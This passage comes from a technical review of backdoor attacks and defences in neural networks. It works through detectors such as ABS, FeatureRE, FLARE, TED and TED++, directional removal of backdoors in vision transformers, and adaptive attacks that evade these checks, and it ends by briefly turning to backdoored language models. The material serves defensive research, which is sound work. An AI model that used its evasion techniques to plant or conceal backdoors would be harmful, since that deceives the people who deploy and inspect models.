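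In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings. This was strong evidence at the time that a single neuron could often switch on a backdoor. ABS relies on that assumption, which Liu, Lee and colleagues warn may not hold for other attacks.

Searching for individual backdoor neurons could fail if the trigger changes many neurons slightly. Suppose it raises each of 100 neurons by 1, and the head gives each a weight of 0.1 in favour of airplane over frog. On a clean frog photograph, frog leads by 6. The trigger adds 100 × 0.1 = 10 to airplane's score, so airplane wins by 4. Deleting one neuron reduces this lead only to 3.9, and the defender would have to delete more than 40 to restore the correct answer. To change the clean photograph's label to airplane by stimulating one of these neurons, the defender would have to raise it by more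 than 60. A neuron that really detects airplanes might need a much smaller increase, so the backdoor neurons wouldn't stand out. If they also help recognise clean images, the pruning defence won't delete them early either.

Testing groups of neurons would help, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and about 3 × 10²⁰ groups of ten.

Later tests suggest that ABS does worse when the trigger isn't a fixed patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, trained 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four attacks. ABS detected 18 of the BadNets networks, 13 of those with a photo filter as the trigger, 11 of the WaNet networks and three of the Input-Aware Dynamic networks. We can't conclude that these backdoors spread over more neurons, because ABS also has to reconstruct a trigger, and it may have found the right neuron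 but failed at that step.

### Values shared by a group of neurons

Wang and colleagues developed a defence, FeatureRE, that searches for a group of neurons without testing every combination. They describe the features of triggered inputs by the set

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t},

where a is a feature vector, m is a mask that selects some of the neurons and t gives the values that those neurons take when the trigger is present. The other neurons can take any value. In the two-dimensional picture from the first section, the square moved a frog from (−3, 0) to (−3, 4). If it also moves a truck to (5, 4), both lie on the line y = 4, and the mask selects only y.

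Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, which is right only if the mask selects one neuron, as with the ridge in ABS. If it selects 25 out of 512, H has 487 dimensions, not the 511 of a hyperplane. Describing the backdoor by H also differs slightly from describing it by a direction. With H, triggered inputs end up with the same values on the selected neurons, whereas a backdoor direction is a vector that the trigger adds to every input's features. The two descriptions agree if those neurons hardly vary on clean inputs.

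Their argument for H is that the trigger works whatever the image shows, so the features that represent it must be orthogonal to all the others. This doesn't follow, as one of the networks described in the first section shows. In that network, the square moves frogs by 6 along the x-axis, into the middle of the airplanes. The trigger works on every frog, but it uses the same coordinate that separates frogs from airplanes.

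Wang and colleagues also plotted the features of six backdoored networks. Two axes of each plot showed the main directions of variation in clean data, and the third showed the overall size of the activations in a group of backdoor neurons. Most triggered inputs had similar values on the third axis, while clean inputs didn't. But they had chosen the 3% of neurons with the most influence on the backdoor, so some separation was to be expected. Activations of the same overall size can also differ from neuron to neuron, since (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length.

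The reconstruction is a better test of the idea. Split the network into a part A that computes features and a part B that turns them into an answer. FeatureRE trains a separate network F to alter images, and adjusts the mask m at the same time, so as to minimise

L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), target label).

Here L is the classification loss, a is the feature vector of a clean image and t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images. The formula replaces the selected entries of a clean feature vector with the values that the altered images produce. Three constraints keep the solution from being trivial:

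- F may change the image only slightly.
- The altered images must have similar values on the selected neurons.
- The mask may cover about 5% of the feature space.

FeatureRE adjusts m by gradient descent instead of trying the groups one by one. If the replacement produces the target label for more than 80% of the images, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. Because F can change each image differently, FeatureRE can also represent triggers that Neural Cleanse cannot represent with its single mask and pattern.

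On average, FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of networks as backdoored or clean, using ten clean images per class. It detected 19 of the 20 networks backdoored with the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, while ABS had detected three. Accuracy rose from 86.5% when the network was split at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.8% when it was split at the last, which suggests that trigger features are easier to isolate in later layers.

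The defender removes a backdoor by reversing the sign of the selected neurons. A neuron that contributed 8 to the target class's score then contributes −8. In five tests, this lowered the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. The neurons in the mask therefore helped cause the attacker's answer, which the plots alone couldn't show.

An attacker can make the group harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues added a training penalty intended to mix trigger features with clean ones, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack still succeeded 93.7% of the time, so a backdoor doesn't need separate trigger features to work. But clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.4%, a loss a victim might notice. The limit on the mask's size is another weakness, because a mask that covers 5% of the 512 neurons captures only a small part of the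 trigger's effect if that effect is spread evenly over all of them.

### Measuring and removing a direction

With access to the trigger, a researcher can measure the whole displacement without choosing any neurons. The backdoor direction is the average

r = (1/n) Σ_i (φ(x_i′) − φ(x_i)),

where x_i is a clean image, x_i′ is the same image with the trigger, and φ gives the activations at the chosen layer. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. This is the quantity that Abad and colleagues computed, and it tells us nothing yet about cause. The network might record "there is a white square here" along some direction that no later layer uses. A plot would then separate triggered from clean inputs perfectly, although changing that part of the features would have no effect on the answer.

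An intervention tests this by changing the activations or weights and observing the output. For example, a layer might receive two numbers, the evidence for a frog and the evidence for a white square, and multiply them by the matrix W with rows (−4, 3) and (3, 4). The head outputs "airplane" if the two entries of the result sum to more than 0, and "frog" otherwise.

| | Layer input | Feature vector | Sum | Answer |
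| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frog A, clean | (1, 0) | (−4, 3) | −1 | frog |
| Frog A, triggered | (1, 1) | (−1, 7) | 6 | airplane |
| Frog B, clean | (2, 0) | (−8, 6) | −2 | frog |
| Frog B, triggered | (2, 3) | (1, 18) | 19 | airplane |

The trigger moves frog A by (3, 4) and frog B by (9, 12). The average is r = (6, 8), which has length 10, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Adding r to the clean vectors, a technique called activation steering, gives (2, 11) and (−2, 14), and the network now calls both frogs airplanes. We can also steer in reverse by subtracting r from the triggered vectors. Frog A becomes (−7, −1), which the network again calls a frog. Frog B becomes (−5, 10), whose sum is 5, so the network still calls it an airplane. The trigger had moved frog B further than average, so subtracting the average shift doesn't fully undo the change.

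Projection removes whatever part of a vector lies along r̂:

z − (r̂ · z) r̂.

For the triggered frogs, r̂ · z is 5 and 15. Projection therefore subtracts (3, 4) from one and (9, 12) from the other, and restores both clean vectors exactly. The defender can build this into the weights, a step known as weight orthogonalisation:

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

The rows of W_new are (−4, 0) and (3, 0). The layer still responds to frogs, but evidence for the square no longer affects its output. The formula requires a vector of length 1. With the unscaled r, the layer's response to the square would be −99 times the original.

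The projection leaves the frog's own vector, (−4, 3), unchanged because it is at right angles to r̂. If frogs and airplanes differed along r̂, removing that direction would make them harder to tell apart.

### Interventions on 33 vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tried these interventions on trained networks. They downloaded backdoored models from BackdoorBench, all with the standard ViT-B/16 architecture. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

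A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a vector called a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and its final value goes to the classifier head. Each of the 12 blocks adds its output to the tokens, and researchers call the running totals the residual stream. Inside a block, attention moves information between tokens, then a small network processes each token separately. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in this design, so we have less reason to expect one neuron per feature than we do in a convolutional network.

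For steering, Karayalçin and colleagues added or subtracted r at a single layer, either in the CLS token alone or in all tokens. They chose the layer where steering success rose most from the previous layer. For the projection, they removed one direction from the initial embedding and from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The method follows work on language models, where a single direction can control whether the model refuses a request.

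The table gives averages for the 33 models that had an ASR of at least 90%. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their original class.

| Measure (%) | CIFAR-10 (12 models) | CIFAR-100 (13) | Tiny-ImageNet (8) | All 33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, unmodified | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Clean accuracy, unmodified | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
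| Clean images sent to the target class by adding r, CLS only | 59.3 | 62.1 | 89.0 | 67.6 |
| Same, all tokens | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 93.7 |
| Recovered accuracy after subtracting r, CLS only | 22.8 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Same, all tokens | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| ASR after projection | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Recovered accuracy after projection | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Clean accuracy after projection | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

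Projection reduced the ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% on average, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Steering was less effective, particularly at reversing the backdoor. Subtracting r from the CLS token restored the original label for only about a fifth of triggered images. This may be partly because, as in the example, subtraction removes a fixed amount of r, while projection removes however much is present. Projection also acts on every layer and every token. Karayalçin and colleagues add that steering is sensitive to its settings, which they didn't tune.

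After projection, recovered accuracy was still 17 points below clean accuracy. The trigger probably causes at least some of this gap by damaging the image, since a patch can hide part of the object. Testing a clean network on the same triggered images would show how much.

Adding r is the weaker of the two tests because a vector pointing towards genuine members of the target class would also change the answer, as in the first section's two-dimensional picture. Projection shows that the backdoor depends on the component along r̂. But the network may also rely on that component to recognise the target class, in which case removing it would lower the ASR by making the network less likely to predict that class.

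Overall clean accuracy can hide this problem. With 100 classes, a network could lose all ability to recognise the target class and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. Something like this seems to have happened to a CIFAR-100 model with the TrojanNN attack, whose patch is designed to excite chosen neurons. After projection, the model's recall, apparently the share of clean target-class images it recognises, fell from 90% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%. An ASR of zero means little in a network that never gives the target label. Even so, the projection undid much of the trigger's effect, since the network assigned 55.7% of triggered images to their original class.

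Other models lost less. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, the target class's recall fell from 94% to 90% for ISSBA and from 94% to 70% for WaNet. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the target class's recall can't have fallen by more than about 15 points on average unless other classes improved. So in most of these models, r̂ was largely specific to the backdoor, though it seems to have overlapped with the target class's features.

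Abbasi and colleagues classify WaNet as a distributed backdoor, yet removing one direction cut its attack success rate from 99.5% to 0.7% in the same Tiny-ImageNet model. A backdoor can involve many layers and filters that all change the features along the same direction.

### Is the backdoor one-dimensional?

The ASR after projection averaged 6.7%, but it varied widely between models. Karayalçin and colleagues report an ASR below 5% for every combination of attack and dataset except Blend on CIFAR-100. For that combination with 5% poisoning, the ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, so the backdoor must have used something outside the direction they removed.

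Different patches of the image contain different parts of Blend's pattern, so the network may need several features to detect it. That can't be the full explanation, because projection worked for Blend on CIFAR-10.

Where the projection did work, the trigger may still have moved the features in more than one direction. Suppose the airplane score minus the frog score is −4 + y + z, and clean frogs have y = z = 0. The trigger moves half of the frogs by 6 along the y-axis and the other half by 6 along the z-axis. Both groups then have a score difference of 2, so the network classifies them as airplanes. The average displacement, (3, 3), would also give a clean frog a difference of 2. Projecting out that direction turns (6, 0) into (3, −3) and (0, 6) into (−3, 3). In both cases y + z is 0, so the attack fails, even though the trigger moved the two groups in perpendicular directions.

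Projection therefore works here even though the displacements are not all the same, because the head's output depends only on the sum. A linear head compares any two classes along a single direction, so a backdoor that reaches the last layer will look close to one-dimensional when judged by its effect on the head's output. To measure the dimension of the displacements themselves, one would compute φ(x′) − φ(x) for each image and find the fraction of the total squared length that lies along the best single direction. In this example, that fraction is at most half.

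The results at earlier layers are more informative because much of the computation still lies ahead. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Blend, adding r to all tokens produced the target label even when done in the earliest layers. But all-token steering uses a separate vector for each token, so it can reproduce each part of the trigger in its place, which may be little different from showing the network the trigger itself. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the early layers haven't yet combined the parts into one representation.

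Steering only the CLS token did almost nothing in the early layers, but then its success usually rose sharply within two or three layers, around the fifth or sixth layer for ISSBA. The three least visible attacks (WaNet, ISSBA and BPP, which coarsens the image's colours) reached CLS earlier than the fixed triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each token can detect such small disturbances by itself, while a fixed pattern needs detectors that depend on position.

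The triggers that change with the image (Input-Aware Dynamic, WaNet and BPP) showed the opposite weakness. In the early layers, adding the same vector to every image succeeded less often than the trigger itself. This fits the previous section's account that varied patterns produce varied features early on and a common shift later.

The timing was similar across datasets and at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, also showed the difference between BadNets and WaNet.

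### Finding the direction without the trigger

Every direction in these experiments came from pairs of images with and without the real trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore don't present the projection as a defence. A defender who had the trigger could also add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain the network on them. Finding the direction without the real trigger is still an open problem, though perhaps a trigger reconstructed by a method such as FeatureRE could be used instead. Even after one trigger's direction is removed, other inputs might still produce the attacker's answer.

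Adversarial examples give partial evidence. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that made the network misclassify clean images, using no information about the trigger. They then measured the cosine between the change in the CLS token and r, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, they compared images that ended up in the target class with those that ended up elsewhere. At the sixth layer, the average cosines were 0.68 and −0.12 for WaNet, and 0.77 and 0.32 for BPP, so the search had found changes that partly imitate these triggers. For BadNets, the averages were 0.03 and 0.04, so misclassification as the target class didn't use the backdoor direction at that layer. The search could change each pixel by at most 8/255, which rules out anything like a visible patch.

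For WaNet, only 60 of 3,200 images ended up in the target class, compared with 999 for BPP. A defender who looked for the most common wrong answer could easily miss the target class.

Starting from triggered images gave more consistent results. The search returned roughly 20% to 50% of them to their original class, and in late layers the change pointed mostly against the backdoor direction r. This test requires triggered images, so it could help a defender who has caught an attack in progress but not one inspecting a newly downloaded model.

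For that defender, Karayalçin and colleagues propose a test that needs only the weights. They reason that a backdoor may create a shortcut, in which early layers write directly along the direction that the head reads for the target class. For each class i, the test multiplies the head's weight vector c_i by the output matrices W of the first few layers, and adds up the entries of |c_iᵀ W| that exceed a threshold t. (The paper's formula counts these entries, while its text adds their values.) It then compares the highest total with the second highest:

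Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t),

where σ is the standard deviation of all the totals except the highest. A Z above 3 marks the top class as a likely target.

The test takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It detected WaNet and BPP easily, was often borderline on ISSBA, and missed patch triggers such as TrojanNN entirely. The result depends on the threshold and the number of layers, which a defender has to choose without knowing the attack. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily. The test may still be useful alongside existing defences for vision transformers, which look for unusual attention patterns and work well only against patches.

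## Do triggered inputs leave the class manifold as they pass through the layers?

The features of triggered inputs usually differ from clean features of the target class at some layers, even if the two look alike at the last layer. Detectors that examine several layers can use this difference. There is much less evidence that triggered inputs leave a curved surface, because the detector built on that idea never fits such a surface, and a simple threshold on distance could explain its results.

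A defender who checks only one layer can miss a triggered input because the network builds up its answer gradually. The first layers respond to edges and colours in small parts of the image, so stamping a white square on a picture of a frog changes their output only around the square. For the attack to succeed, the features at the last layer have to lie in the airplane decision region, perhaps among those of real airplanes. Somewhere in between, the features stop resembling a frog's but don't yet resemble an airplane's. A defender who looks only at the first or last layers may therefore see nothing unusual. The best layer to check also depends on the attack, since some triggers took effect earlier than others in the vision transformers of the last section.

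### Finding the most revealing layer

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024) traced triggered inputs through the layers for six attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA. They trained a ResNet-18 and a smaller MobileNetV2 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At every layer, they averaged the features of clean target-class images to get a centroid. They then measured the cosine similarity between this centroid and the features of clean and triggered images that the network assigned to the target class.

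In the second half of the network, the clean images turned towards the centroid first. The triggered images followed once the trigger had taken effect, so the gap between the two groups was largest shortly before the triggered images caught up. In the MobileNetV2 trained on traffic signs, BadNets inputs had become similar to clean ones by the last layer of the feature extractor, the layer most clustering defences use.

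A defender without triggered inputs can't measure the gap between triggered and clean features, but can see at which layers the features of clean images change direction. Jebreel and colleagues use these changes to choose which layers to analyse.

1. For each layer in the second half, compute the average similarity between a class's clean images and their centroid.
2. Find the layer at which this average rises most from the layer before.
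3. For each clean image, add up its similarities at this layer and the two before it. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these sums.
4. Flag an incoming image assigned to the class if its own sum is far below the mean. They recommend a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations.

Suppose clean images have average similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 at six successive layers. The largest rise comes at the fourth layer, so the defender adds up each image's similarities at the second, third and fourth. The sums for clean images average 1.87, and if their standard deviation is 0.10, the cut-off is 1.62. A triggered image with similarities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.50 has a sum of 1.40, which is below the cut-off, so the defender catches it even if its similarity reaches 0.90 at the last layer.

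On average, the method caught 98.1% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones; on GTSRB, it caught all triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Activation Clustering caught 96.9% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on GTSRB, and wrongly flagged 31.8% and 12.3% of clean inputs, respectively. If the clean sums were normally distributed, a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would reject only 0.6% of clean inputs, so the GTSRB sums evidently fit a normal distribution less well than the CIFAR-10 sums.

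The method describes each class by one average direction per layer and does not use a manifold, which was enough for these six attacks. Jebreel and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that trains the network to reduce the angle between poisoned and clean features at each layer. The method caught a slightly smaller share of triggered inputs and the attack success rate stayed about the same, but clean accuracy dropped so much that they think a user would reject the model. Attackers may be able to avoid this drop, since Xia and colleagues lost only half a percentage point of clean accuracy when they penalised feature differences at three depths.

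### Combining evidence from all layers

All-to-all attacks make it harder to choose a layer. In these attacks, the trigger moves each class to the next one, so in CIFAR-10's usual order a triggered frog becomes a horse and a triggered horse becomes a ship. The network therefore has to represent the object as well as the trigger. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that networks also learn these backdoors more slowly. With a single target class, the attack success rate of BadNets and WaNet climbed quickly towards 100% during the first ten passes over the data. In the all-to-all versions, it stayed below clean accuracy.

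Hou and colleagues then compared layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 after 10% of the training set had been poisoned. They made t-SNE plots of 2,000 randomly chosen training samples, about 200 of which would have been poisoned. With all-to-all BadNets, poisoned and clean samples separated in shallow and middle layers, such as the sixth and tenth, but less in deeper ones. With all-to-all WaNet, they barely separated in most layers.

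The BadNets result is what we'd expect if early layers respond to the white square in much the same way on every object. Later layers have to group triggered frogs with horses and triggered horses with ships, which splits up the poisoned samples. With ten classes, each would contain only about 20 of the poisoned samples in the plot. WaNet has no fixed patch for an early layer to detect, but its samples are still separable, as FLARE's own detection results show.

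FLARE is a method for cleaning a training set without any trusted samples. It works as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the output of every channel for every training image.
2. Measure how unusual each output is for its channel, using the mean and variance that the network's batch-normalisation layers already store.
3. Keep only the most unusual value from each channel, and join the values from all layers into one long vector per image.
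4. Reduce these vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. Then build a tree of clusters, in which large groups split into smaller ones as the required density rises.
5. Leave out the last layer, then the last two and so on, until the clean images form one stable group.
6. Split the data into two groups and remove the one that holds together over the wider range of densities.

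The second step uses the height of a bell curve. For a channel with mean 0 and variance 1, outputs of 0.2, −0.5, 1 and 4 at four positions give heights of 0.391, 0.352, 0.242 and 0.0001. FLARE keeps the smallest height, 0.0001. Without the output of 4, it would have kept 0.242. The paper's formula leaves out the square in the exponent, which would make unusually low outputs look ordinary. This is probably a misprint, because according to the text the method picks up extremes in both directions.

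The fifth step removes the layers that separate clean frog images from clean airplane images. In one test, omitting this step raised the share of clean samples wrongly flagged from 0% to 20.2%. Hou and colleagues discuss this in connection with attacks such as WaNet that add cover samples. The cover samples made up 20% of the training set, so FLARE may have been grouping them with the poisoned samples.

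In tests of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 97.9% of the poisoned samples in 20 of them, 95.8% for all-to-all WaNet and 80.5% for a version of WaNet that assigns random labels. It never flagged more than 0.3% of clean samples. Activation Clustering, which looks only at the last hidden layer, found almost none of the poisoned samples in any all-to-all attack. FLARE's 95.8% for all-to-all WaNet means that the layers together contain a clear signal, despite the mixed plots.

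These attacks used 5,000 poisoned samples, compared with 150 in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A much smaller group might not form a stable cluster. FLARE's results also aren't evidence about a class manifold, because the method detects extreme channel outputs and by design excludes the layers where the classes are most distinct.

### TED: the rank of the nearest neighbour

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed TED in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. TED follows each input through the layers while the network is in use. The defender needs a few clean images of every class. When the network labels an input "airplane", the defender ranks all the clean images at each layer by how close their features are to the input's, and records the rank of the nearest airplane.

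With 50 clean images, a real airplane might have ranks of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 at five successive layers. A frog image with the trigger patch starts out near other frogs and may have ranks of 9, 12, 15, 6 and 1. TED then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main ways the clean images' lists of ranks vary, and flags inputs whose lists don't fit that pattern.

Ranks put all layers on the same scale, since they don't change if every distance at a layer doubles. Mo and colleagues describe using ranks as a move from metric to topological properties, although the ranks are still computed from distances.

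TED is designed to counter SSDT, an attack by the same researchers that combines a source-specific backdoor with input-specific triggers. The attacker controls the whole training process and makes triggered inputs hard to distinguish from clean ones by the features that earlier detectors examine. But a source-specific backdoor has to recognise the input's true class before it can act, so the early features should still lie near that class, and TED checks for this.

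Attackers can adapt to TED too. *TED-LaST* (2025) considers attacks that distort the pattern of neighbours across layers. To counter them, it fits a separate PCA model for each class and gives some layers more weight. This improves on TED without modelling a surface.

Another weakness is that a rank doesn't record how far away the neighbour is. Suppose a patched frog's features are far from those of every clean image, but an airplane's are slightly closer than the rest. The frog's rank is then 1, the same as for a real airplane in the middle of its class.

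### TED++: a tube around the manifold

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, try to restore the missing information about distance. They assume that the clean features of a class c at layer ℓ lie on a smooth surface M, and define a tubular neighbourhood around it:

T(τ) = {z : d(z, M) ≤ τ}.

Here d(z, M) is the distance from z to the nearest point of M, and τ is the tube's radius. If M is a curve in the plane, the tube is a strip that extends τ on either side of the curve. A triggered input can leave the strip and still have an airplane as its nearest clean neighbour.

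Le and colleagues don't know M, so they replace d(z, M) with the distance to the nearest clean sample of the predicted class. To choose the radius τ, they take the ⌈βm⌉ clean samples nearest to the input from each class, where m is the number of clean samples per class. They set τ to the largest distance between any two of these samples that share a class. They use β = 0.5, so with five clean samples per class, they take three from each.

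At one layer, for example, the three nearest clean airplanes might be 1.2, 1.7 and 2.0 apart. If no other class gives a larger distance, τ is 2.0. If a patched frog's features lie 3.1 from the nearest clean airplane and at least 3.4 from everything else, TED gives it rank 1. TED++ gives it the worst possible rank, 50, because 3.1 is greater than τ. A real airplane 1.4 from its nearest clean airplane is inside the tube and keeps its ordinary rank.

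The final score uses the whole sequence of ranks, R. PCA finds the K directions that best describe the clean sequences. If U is the matrix with these directions as columns, the rebuilt sequence and its error are

R̂ = UUᵀR and e = ‖R − R̂‖².

A large error marks the input as suspicious. Suppose there are three layers and a single direction, proportional to (3, 2, 1). The entries decrease because clean inputs are easier to match to their own class in later layers. A clean sequence of ranks (5, 4, 3) has an error of 1.7, while a triggered sequence (6, 1, 2) has an error of 6.4 under TED. If TED++ replaces the middle rank of the triggered sequence with 50, the error rises to 1,511.

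Le and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Input-Aware Dynamic, TrojanNN, TaCT, SSDT and the two adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues. They also tested four of these on Tiny-ImageNet, and used a ResNet-18 throughout. The table gives the AUROC with five clean samples per class for TED and TED++. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IBD-PSC, a detector from 2024, amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the answer changes.

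| Dataset and attack | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, average of nine | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| GTSRB, average of nine | 0.837 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, average of four | 0.821 | 0.693 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive Blend | 0.859 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| GTSRB, adaptive patch | 0.971 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB, adaptive Blend | 0.864 | 0.740 | 0.969 |
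| Tiny-ImageNet, adaptive patch | 0.999 | 0.585 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-10, SSDT | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

TED++ has the best average on every dataset, but IBD-PSC does better against five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10. TED++ has the higher average because IBD-PSC does worse against the adaptive attacks and TaCT, and no better than chance against SSDT.

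Small differences in this table probably mean little. All the CIFAR-10 values for TED and TED++ are multiples of 1/2,500, which is what a test with 50 clean and 50 triggered inputs would produce. With so few inputs, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02. TED++'s improvement over TED on adaptive Blend, from 0.623 to 0.931, is far too large to be noise.

The tube helps most when clean samples are scarce. With 20 per class, TED++ averages 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.980 on GTSRB, compared with 0.870 and 0.952 for TED. With two per class, TED++ still averages 0.946 and 0.878, while TED falls to 0.692 and 0.650.

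The two-sample results can't come from the radius formula as written. With m = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula selects one sample per class, and the distance from that sample to itself is zero. The tube then has no thickness, so almost every input gets the worst rank at every layer. Elsewhere, Le and colleagues describe the radius as the largest distance from the input's nearest neighbour to that neighbour's own nearest neighbours. That definition works with two samples and is probably closer to what they ran.

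Qi and colleagues built their adaptive attacks to show that latent separability can fail. Le and colleagues argue that this isn't entirely accurate, because poisoned and clean samples separate in most layers even under those attacks. Both can be right, since Qi and colleagues studied a single layer near the end of the network. But the adaptive attacks predate TED++, so they weren't designed to evade it. A harder test would use an attacker who controls training and penalises the distance from each triggered input to its nearest clean airplane image at every layer.

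### Does the evidence require a surface?

Le and colleagues call the class surfaces "conceptual", and their test does not use them. With five clean samples, the tube is five balls, one around each sample, which can approximate a curved surface poorly. Suppose airplane features lie on a circle of radius 5, and two neighbouring clean samples are 60 degrees apart. A real airplane halfway between them on the circle is 2.6 from each. With a tube radius of 2.0, TED++ puts it outside the tube, although it is on the surface. A point 1.5 outside the circle, directly out from one of the samples, is off the surface, but TED++ accepts it.

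The main evidence for the surface is a set of UMAP plots of CIFAR-10 features under the TrojanNN attack. In the first of four layers, the triggered inputs lie among the clean ones. They then drift away, and most move outside the shaded tube, although their nearest clean neighbour is still a target-class image. By the last plot, they have rejoined the clean inputs. The plots illustrate well why it helps to look at several layers, but UMAP, like t-SNE, can distort larger distances, so a curve in the plot may not be real.

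High dimensions cause a further problem, known as distance concentration: random points tend to be almost equally far from each other. If clean features varied independently with variance 1 in d directions, two of them would typically be √(2d) apart, with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is. With 512 directions, that is 32 give or take 1. The nearest of 50 clean samples would be about 30 away and the farthest about 34. A trigger that moved the features by 4 along one direction would be obvious along that direction, but it would raise the typical distance only from 32 to

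√(32² + 4²) ≈ 32.2.

If clean features varied in only ten directions, they would typically be about 4.5 apart, and a shift of 4 at right angles to all ten would raise this distance to 6. Le and colleagues cite the concentration of distances to explain why TED's ranks fail, but it would also weaken their own distance threshold. The threshold's success therefore suggests that clean features vary mostly in a few directions, though the features could still lie on a flat sheet.

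Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the class itself matters. They withheld the clean samples of 40% of the classes. If the network predicted one of the missing classes, TED++ compared the input with samples of the most likely remaining class. The average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.957 to 0.869 on GTSRB. If the signal came only from leaving the surface of the predicted class, comparing an input classified as an airplane with birds should reveal very little. Le and colleagues explain that clean inputs of different classes lie fairly close together, while poisoned ones lie farther away, so TED++ is partly testing distance from clean features in general. The averages don't show how often the attacker's target class was among the missing ones, so we can't tell how much this general distance contributes.

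Fitting a surface also requires trustworthy samples. In *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor survives if the defender first compresses the poisoned data with a method that learns its low-dimensional structure. They used UMAP and autoencoders (networks trained to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild it), then trained a classifier on the compressed data.

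The trigger usually survived dimensionality reduction. When an autoencoder reduced handwritten digits to two numbers, accuracy was still 95%, and with 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 99%. On CIFAR-10, two numbers allowed only about 50% accuracy, but the ASR still reached 96%. UMAP was harder to attack. With 10% of the digits poisoned, the average ASR was 75%, and a clean-label attack succeeded only about 1% of the time. However, UMAP couldn't produce a satisfactory two-dimensional version of CIFAR-10, so it wasn't a general solution.

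These methods learn the structure of all the data they receive, including the poison, so the patched images can become part of the learned surface. TED++ avoids this problem by relying on clean samples, which a defender may not have.

Comparing TED++ with a simple count would show how much it gains from its ranks and PCA. The count would be the number of layers at which an input's nearest clean airplane is farther away than τ. It might perform almost as well as TED++, because a single worst rank accounted for nearly all of the error in the worked example. If it did, TED++ would be best understood as a distance threshold applied at many layers.

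To test for curvature, researchers would need many more clean samples, perhaps the thousands per class in CIFAR-10. They could then fit a flat model and a curved model of each class at every layer, and compare the two on held-out inputs. The most informative inputs would be clean and triggered ones at the same distance from their nearest clean sample, since a distance threshold can't separate them. On the circle of airplane features, moving 1.5 along the curve and moving 1.5 away from it give the same distance from the starting sample, but only the second move leaves the surface. The flat model would miss triggered inputs that land inside the circle, because the centre is the average of all airplanes even though no airplane lies there. If the curved model caught many triggered inputs that both the distance threshold and the flat model missed, that would be good evidence that the shape of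 the surface matters.

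## Where does a backdoor sit in a model that has no fixed classes?

In an image encoder, the best-studied attacks send all triggered inputs to nearly the same point in feature space, and the attacker can choose that point before anyone has defined a class. In language models, a trigger seems to shift the activations in a fairly consistent direction, but the evidence comes from a few models, all deliberately backdoored for research.

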